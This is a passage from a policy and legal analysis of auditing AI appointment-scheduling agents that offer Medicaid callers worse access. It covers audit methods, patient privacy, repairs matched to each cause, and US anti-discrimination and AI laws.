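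*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often see behavior that controlled tests miss. An auditor of a scheduling system can combine inside access with outside observation by placing test calls and then finding those calls in the logs. She knows what each caller said and what the agent offered, so if the logs don't match, she may have received records from another version of the system.

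### Trade secrets and patient privacy

Vendors object that inside access could expose their trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, especially for prompts and scoring formulas, which a competitor could copy from a single page. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model, or work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They also propose confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors, which can deter leaks. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that protects both the model and the auditor's test material, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, but only on small systems that were not in production.

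The objection is weaker for the clinic's own rules, because the vendor did not invent them. An auditor may not need to read the vendor's formula either, if she can switch it off and measure the result. But she would have to trust that the vendor had really switched it off, so someone independent should run the test environment or watch the vendor run it.

Patient privacy is a stronger objection, because call recordings can contain names, symptoms and member numbers. Replaying the auditor's own test calls avoids most of this problem, since the patients in them are invented. The test environment can also include invented returning patients whose plans are already on file, which a phone audit can't easily arrange. The copied calendar needs to show only which slots are taken, so patients' identities can be removed.

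Invented patients may not show how the agent treats real ones, who interrupt, forget their plan's name or call about several problems at once. When the auditor studies real calls, she can protect patients' privacy by using transcripts instead of recordings, removing names, and shifting all the dates in a record by the same number of days, which preserves the waiting times. She has to keep the type of insurance to make the comparison. HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, generally lets a clinic share patient records with a contractor that reviews its services, if the contractor agrees in writing to protect them. An outside researcher without such an agreement will usually need data that no longer identify anyone, or the patients' permission.

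## How the cause changes the remedy

The reason Medicaid callers wait longer determines who has to change the system and how. If the health system configured a rule, it can repeal or justify it. If the vendor set a default, the vendor has to change it, ideally for every customer. If the model learned the behavior, there is no rule to delete, so the vendor has to restrict the information the model receives or the decisions it makes, or use a different model.

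### Repairs for each cause

A clinic can delete a Medicaid cap in minutes if it finds every copy. The cap might be in the rules engine, the system prompt and the notes that receptionists use when the agent transfers a call. If the clinic removes it only from the rules engine, the model and the receptionists may keep applying it.

A clinic that keeps the rule should be able to give a reason, such as low fees or slow authorizations, and the rule should go no further than the reason requires. In the ten-slot example, the employee who handles authorizations may work only at the two times open to Medicaid patients. She could still request approval on Tuesday for a visit the following Monday, so her hours justify requiring some advance notice for Medicaid visits but not closing the other eight slots. An expiry date on the rule would make someone check whether the reason still holds.

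A clinic can often change a vendor default for itself, but the vendor's other customers will still have the same gap. In the example of the slow coverage check, the vendor could raise its limit from five seconds to ten, which is long enough for a Medicaid system that takes seven. Changing only the template for new customers would leave existing customers with the old limit, so the vendor has to update their systems too. It also has to warn them first, because some may have built their own rules around the old setting.

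Hiding insurance from the model until the caller has chosen a slot takes some redesign, because the agent needs to offer doctors who accept the caller's plan. Separate software can collect the plan, check the coverage and list the slots the caller may book. The model gets the list without the plan and helps the caller choose a slot. It receives the plan only afterward, when it may have to explain a copayment. A caller may still say "I'm on Medicaid" mid-conversation, so the software has to remove such phrases from the transcript. The list can also reveal the plan if every slot is at the one site that takes Medicaid patients.

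Ordinary code can also pick the three earliest slots that the caller may book, which the model then reads out. The vendor should set the number of further searches in code as well, since a model that can't choose the date may still stop searching sooner for Medicaid callers. This design is less flexible, so a caller who can come only when her sister is free to drive her may be offered three dates she can't use.

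Changing the model or its instructions is the least certain repair. In the epilepsy experiment described earlier, an instruction to disregard irrelevant facts removed one model's bias and worsened another's. The vendor has to retest the new version with the full system prompt and enough calls. If the agent books 90% of callers on each plan, the margin of error on the difference after *n* calls per plan is:

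*margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n)*

With 40 calls per plan, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a retest that found no gap would be weak evidence that none exists. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 1,730 calls per plan, which is practical only in a test environment.

These fixes help future callers but not those who have already hung up without an appointment. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm from AI products: recourse, which halts the harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention. In scheduling, a clinic could correct the harm by searching its call logs for Medicaid callers who got no appointment, then phoning to offer them the earliest openings. It can start before it knows the cause.

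### Repairs that miss the cause

Suppose the clinic with the ten-slot cap blames the language model. The vendor spends two months retraining it on calls in which patients on every plan get the earliest slot on the list. The retrained model may well offer the earliest listed slot every time. But the rules engine still applies the cap before the model receives a Medicaid caller's list, so the caller may hear that there are no openings.

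A retest might seem to show that the retraining worked if the testers phone when the cap makes no difference, because both callers would get the same offer, as they would have before the retraining. The retest has to cover the calendar conditions in which the auditor found the gap.

Other mismatches fail in similar ways.

| Repair | Clinic's Medicaid cap | Vendor's five-second limit | Model that skips early slots for Medicaid callers |
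|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic deletes the cap | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Vendor lengthens the limit | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
| Vendor hides the plan from the model | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes, if nothing else reveals the plan |
| Vendor has code choose the slot | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap in dates closes |

The wrong repair can also make matters worse. If the old model sometimes transferred frustrated Medicaid callers to a receptionist who made exceptions, replacing it with strict code would enforce the cap on everyone. When two causes combine, as in the replay example with a 40-point gap, repairing only one leaves part of the gap.

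### Section 1557

Section 1557 of the ACA, the main federal ban on discrimination in health care, applies to health programs that receive federal money, including clinics that take Medicaid. The protected traits are race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024, text as of July 16, 2026). Insurance is not among them, so a clinic doesn't violate Section 1557 merely by putting Medicaid callers behind commercially insured ones.

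One part of the rule covers patient care decision support tools, meaning any tools, automated or not, that support clinical decisions. Clinics must make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use a protected trait as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those that do. In the Federal Register (2024), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained that this part does not apply to patient scheduling unrelated to clinical decision-making. An agent that only reads out open slots is therefore probably exempt. An agent that asks about a patient's knee, judges how urgent the problem is and picks a date accordingly may not be, because judging urgency is a clinical decision.

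Scheduling remains subject to the general ban even when this part doesn't apply, because Section 1557 covers all the operations of a clinic or physician's practice that receives federal money. HHS also wrote that the whole rule prohibits proxy discrimination, in which an organization uses another variable as a stand-in for a protected trait. Insurance could be a proxy if, for example, a clinic limited Medicaid patients to see fewer Black patients.

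If HHS finds discrimination, it can order a remedy for people who would have been patients without it, according to the eCFR. That could include callers who never got an appointment. If one recipient of federal money controls another, HHS can require either or both to act, so a health system might have to correct what one of its clinics did. HHS probably can't require most vendors to act, because selling software to a clinic doesn't make a company a recipient of federal aid.

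### Rules that refer to insurance

Some narrower rules protect patients by insurance or source of payment. Under 42 CFR 438.206, a federal regulation on Medicaid managed care, plans must ensure that their doctors offer Medicaid enrollees hours of operation no shorter than those they offer commercial enrollees. For doctors who see only Medicaid managed-care patients, the comparison is instead with the hours offered to patients whose care Medicaid pays for directly.

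It is unclear whether the ten-slot cap would break this rule. The clinic is open to all patients at the same times, but a Medicaid patient can get a new-patient visit at only two of those times. The duty also falls on the plan, which must enforce it through its contract with the clinic. The plan could still demand that the clinic correct the restriction if a vendor default or the model caused it, because the regulation concerns the hours offered, not the reason for them.

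The Medicaid statute separately requires states to pay enough that enrollees have at least as much access to care as the general population in their area. This "equal access" provision addresses low fees, the reason many clinics give for their caps. But it binds states rather than clinics, and in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015) the Supreme Court held that providers could not sue to enforce it. Federal law also doesn't generally require private practices to accept Medicaid.

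Emergency care has stricter protection. Under the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, a hospital may not delay a screening examination or stabilizing treatment to ask how a patient will pay or whether she has insurance. An AI agent checking in patients at an emergency department therefore may not hold up the examination until an eligibility service replies, even if a vendor's default order of questions causes the delay. The law doesn't cover someone phoning an orthopedic clinic about a routine visit, because she hasn't come to an emergency department.

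New York's hospital regulations (10 NYCRR 405.7) give patients a right to treatment without discrimination by source of payment, among other grounds. This is much closer to a ban on the insurance gap, and a New York hospital would find it hard to defend a configured rule that reserves early slots for commercially insured patients. The regulation wouldn't cover an independent orthopedic practice, and it seems to be untested for appointments that an AI agent chooses.

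In January 2025, California's attorney general issued a legal advisory on AI in health care that gives examples of uses that may violate existing state law. One is double-booking a patient because software predicts that she is the type of person who will miss the visit, which is the no-show overbooking discussed earlier. The advisory addresses both the companies that develop such systems and the health care organizations that use them, so a California clinic can't safely assume that only the vendor is responsible for the software's predictions.

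### Intent and effect

American discrimination law recognizes two kinds of claim. An intent-based claim (disparate treatment) requires proof that someone treated people differently because of a protected trait. An effect-based claim (disparate impact) requires proof that a seemingly neutral practice harms one protected group more than others. The organization can usually defend the practice as necessary, and the claimant can respond that a less harmful alternative would serve the same purpose.

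A Medicaid cap shows that a clinic intended to limit Medicaid patients. It doesn't show intent in the legal sense unless the clinic imposed the cap because of a protected trait, such as race. An effect-based claim could instead start from who has Medicaid. Take the replay example, in which the agent booked 90% of commercial callers and 50% of Medicaid callers, and assume that 60% of the clinic's Black callers and 30% of its white callers have Medicaid, while the rest have commercial insurance. Then:

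*Black callers booked = 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66%*

*white callers booked = 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 90% = 78%*

The 40-point gap by insurance becomes a 12-point gap by race. Federal guidelines on hiring treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Here the ratio is 85%, so even a 40-point insurance gap would pass that rough test. Matched calls can't show what shares of callers have Medicaid, so a claimant would need the clinic's own figures.

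The cause of the gap affects intent-based claims most. With a configured rule, an email or memo may show the motive. With a vendor default, the clinic's managers may not have known about the setting. A language model has no intent that a court would recognize, so a claim about learned behavior would have to rest on what the people who built or used the model knew. An effect-based claim avoids these problems, so it is more useful for learned behavior.

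### The federal retreat and Texas

Effect-based claims have lost much of their federal support since 2025. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to end inquiries into disparate impact, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. The stated reason was that the theory forces employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the effect-based provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the federal ban on race discrimination in programs that receive federal money.

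An executive order can't repeal a statute or stop a state from enforcing its own laws, and Law360 reports that New York and New Jersey have moved in the opposite direction. But the federal retreat matters more in health care than in hiring, because private individuals have been unable to sue under the Title VI regulations over a policy's discriminatory effects since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Courts have disagreed about whether Section 1557 lets patients bring such suits. A patient with an effect-based claim about race may therefore depend on federal agencies that have orders not to pursue it.

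The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Insurance type isn't a protected class, so showing that a clinic told its AI agent to delay Medicaid callers would not establish a violation of this provision without further evidence, for example about race. The act also requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in connection with their care, but patients can't learn from that notice whether their insurance affected the appointment date.

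### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, signed on May 14, 2026, drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

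The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates software that materially influences "consequential decisions", including decisions about access to health care. It excludes routine scheduling only if the scheduling doesn't materially influence access to a service. Refusing Medicaid callers, or offering them dates two weeks later, would arguably fall outside that exclusion. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on August 11, which Seyfarth, a law firm, summarizes as excluding "scheduling" among other low-risk functions. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for October 26.

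Most of this debate won't matter to clinics, because the act exempts organizations covered by HIPAA, and their contractors, from its main duties. A provider qualifies for the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. Exempt clinics only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus fuller disclosures if the software determines eligibility for financial assistance.

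Clinics and their vendors are exempt from duties that would have helped auditors. Other developers must tell customers about material updates, including changes to default settings, and keep version identifiers and change logs for three years. After an adverse decision, other companies must explain the software's role and, where commercially reasonable, offer review by a person who can overrule it. A health system could write the same terms into its contract with a scheduling vendor.

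The exemption does not list the act's liability section, under which courts divide fault between the developer and the organization using the software when someone brings a claim under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. But that section uses terms defined in a section from which clinics are exempt, so a court may have to decide whether the fault rules apply to clinics at all. Insurance type is not a protected trait in Colorado's law on access to businesses and clinics, so a patient would also have to connect the gap to race, disability or another listed trait.

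If the liability section applies, the cause would affect who pays. A developer is liable only if the customer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. A shipped default easily meets that test. A cap that the vendor's installer entered at the clinic's request might meet it too, because the vendor configured it. If the clinic added the cap later against the vendor's instructions, the vendor would probably not be liable.

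Suppose a court awarded a patient $50,000 and found the clinic 70% at fault and the vendor 30%. The clinic would owe $35,000 and the vendor $15,000. The act creates no new right to collect the whole sum from either one, so if the vendor went bankrupt, the patient might lose the $15,000. The act also voids contract terms that would make either one cover damages for the other's own discrimination. A developer can still rely on such a term if it met its documentation duties and the customer used the software in an unintended way.

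A court can't take these percentages directly from a replay experiment, because the results don't determine how to divide a joint effect. Fault also depends on conduct, so a clinic that knowingly wrote the cap may deserve more of the blame than a vendor that failed to foresee how its model would react to an empty list.

### Vendor liability and *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination concerns hiring, not health care. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other companies, over alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. He argued that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software, rather than as his employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

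In July 2024 a federal court in California let that argument proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to Workday their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates. The degree of automation was important to the decision. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* says the court also distinguished agents from employment agencies, which face different restrictions.

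*OFCCP Week In Review* (Fox, Chambers and Hackerott, 2024) reported that the effect-based claims survived that order but the claim of intentional discrimination did not. On May 16, 2025, the court conditionally certified the age claim as a collective action that may include millions of applicants. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring effect-based claims, according to HR Dive. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing, 2026) interprets the court's March 6 order as changing little. None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminated.

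Booking is also work that clinics used to give to their own staff. An AI agent that refuses callers without human review is more like software that rejects applicants than like a spreadsheet. A vendor would have a better defense if its agent only collected preferences and left the booking to staff.

The comparison has a serious weakness, though. Federal employment statutes define an employer to include its agents, which gave Mobley a way to sue the vendor. Section 1557 applies to recipients of federal money and a few government bodies. A patient would probably have to sue the clinic, which could then try to recover from the vendor under their contract. *Mobley* is therefore evidence that courts will look at what a vendor's software does, but weaker evidence that patients can sue scheduling vendors.

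### If patients wait just as long

If a patient with a painful knee waits 21 days for a visit while her neighbor waits 6, her knee hurts just as much whether a manager, a vendor or a model caused the difference. To her, the search for a cause may look like an excuse for delay. The search can take months, and each company has a reason to prolong it, as the fictional hiring dispute described earlier illustrates. A law that required proof of the cause before any remedy would favor the companies that keep the worst records.

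This objection is right about the duty to act. A health system can measure its insurance gap and begin to correct it without knowing the cause. Staff could review every Medicaid call that ended without an appointment, on the same day, and phone the caller with any slot her plan allows. That would help whether the cause was a cap, a slow coverage check or the model. These reviews would be expensive to continue permanently, but they would protect patients while the auditor reads the logs.

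The permanent repair still depends on the source, for the reasons in the table above, and penalties should depend on it too. Fining a vendor for a cap that the clinic set would give the clinic no reason to remove it, and fining a clinic for a default it couldn't see would leave the vendor free to ship the same default to other clinics.

Judging a clinic by effect alone can also blame it for gaps that an insurer caused. Some gaps exist because an insurer has refused a contract or requires authorization for every visit. A duty based on effect therefore needs an exception for gaps that the clinic can explain. The clinic should have to provide the explanation because it has the contracts and the rules, while patients and outside auditors would have to guess.

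Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, take a similar view of regulated businesses in the United Kingdom and the European Union. They observe that developers know their models' limitations but not how users will apply them, and that users may not know those limitations. They would keep the user primarily responsible and also hold others responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Microsoft, which sells AI to such businesses, funded the research, although the proposal would increase the responsibility of companies like it. Applied to scheduling, the proposal would keep the clinic answerable to the patient and make the vendor answerable for defaults and tests that only it controls.

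A duty based on effect could itself harm Medicaid patients. A clinic could close its measured gap by ending its Medicaid contracts, which private practices are generally free to do, because the comparison covers only the plans a clinic accepts. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking clinics to correct a gap before asking them to pay for it, and by counting refusals as well as waiting times. But a clinic that loses money on each Medicaid visit might still leave the program in response to a strict scheduling rule.

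### Keeping a default after an audit

An audit report changes what the parties know. In the earlier example, a five-second limit on coverage checks sent Medicaid callers to a callback list more often than commercial callers. Before the audit, the clinic's managers had never heard of the setting. Six months after the auditor explained what it did and told them the vendor could change it, the limit was still five seconds.

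The managers have chosen the limit in the ordinary sense of the word, but they may not have meant to delay Medicaid patients. They may simply have been busy. The legal meaning of intent is narrower still. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, and that awareness of the harm is not enough. The case involved a constitutional claim, but courts have also applied its test to Title VI. Under that test, leaving the default in place would not prove intent to discriminate by race, though it could be evidence of it.

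Disability claims may be easier. Many federal appeals courts award damages for disability discrimination if an organization was deliberately indifferent, meaning it knew a violation was substantially likely and failed to act. A patient might have such a claim if the audit showed that the callback list was mostly cutting off patients who qualify for Medicaid through a disability. She would still have to show that being cut off denied her access because of her disability, and a quarter-day difference in average waiting time probably wouldn't prove that.

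Providers told HHS that they don't design patient care decision support tools and can't audit all of them. HHS did not require providers to obtain developers' training data, but wrote that a provider that "knows or should know" a tool could discriminate should consult public sources or ask the developer. A clinic with an audit report on file could hardly claim it didn't know. Most scheduling software is probably exempt from that part of the rule, but the same standard would suit a contract between a clinic and its vendor.

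Knowledge affects penalties in Colorado too. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, but can skip this step if the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. Because of the act's health care exemption, few clinics will ever face this rule over scheduling. The distinction is still sensible, because it treats a company that fixes a problem after learning of it differently from one that does nothing.

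If clinics are liable only for violations they know about, a cautious lawyer might advise them against an audit. Texas's act addresses this by giving a defense to those who discover a violation through testing. A "should know" standard addresses it by also making clinics liable for violations they should have discovered. The two can operate together, provided the defense covers only companies that correct what they find.

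How long a clinic may keep a known default depends on its reason for keeping it. A vendor may need several weeks to test a longer limit, because callers might hang up during the extra silence. If the clinic records this reason, sets a date for the change and has staff return calls within the hour, it has not adopted the gap as its policy. If meeting minutes show that managers kept the limit because commercially insured patients were filling the early slots, the default has become a configured rule. At a New York hospital, that decision could violate the right to treatment regardless of source of payment, even without proof of discrimination by race or disability.

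The vendor also learns from one clinic's audit about a default that all its customers may have, and most of them won't know about it until the vendor tells them. If the vendor corrects the setting only for the clinic that complained, it knowingly leaves the others with the gap, and their managers still don't know there is a decision to make.
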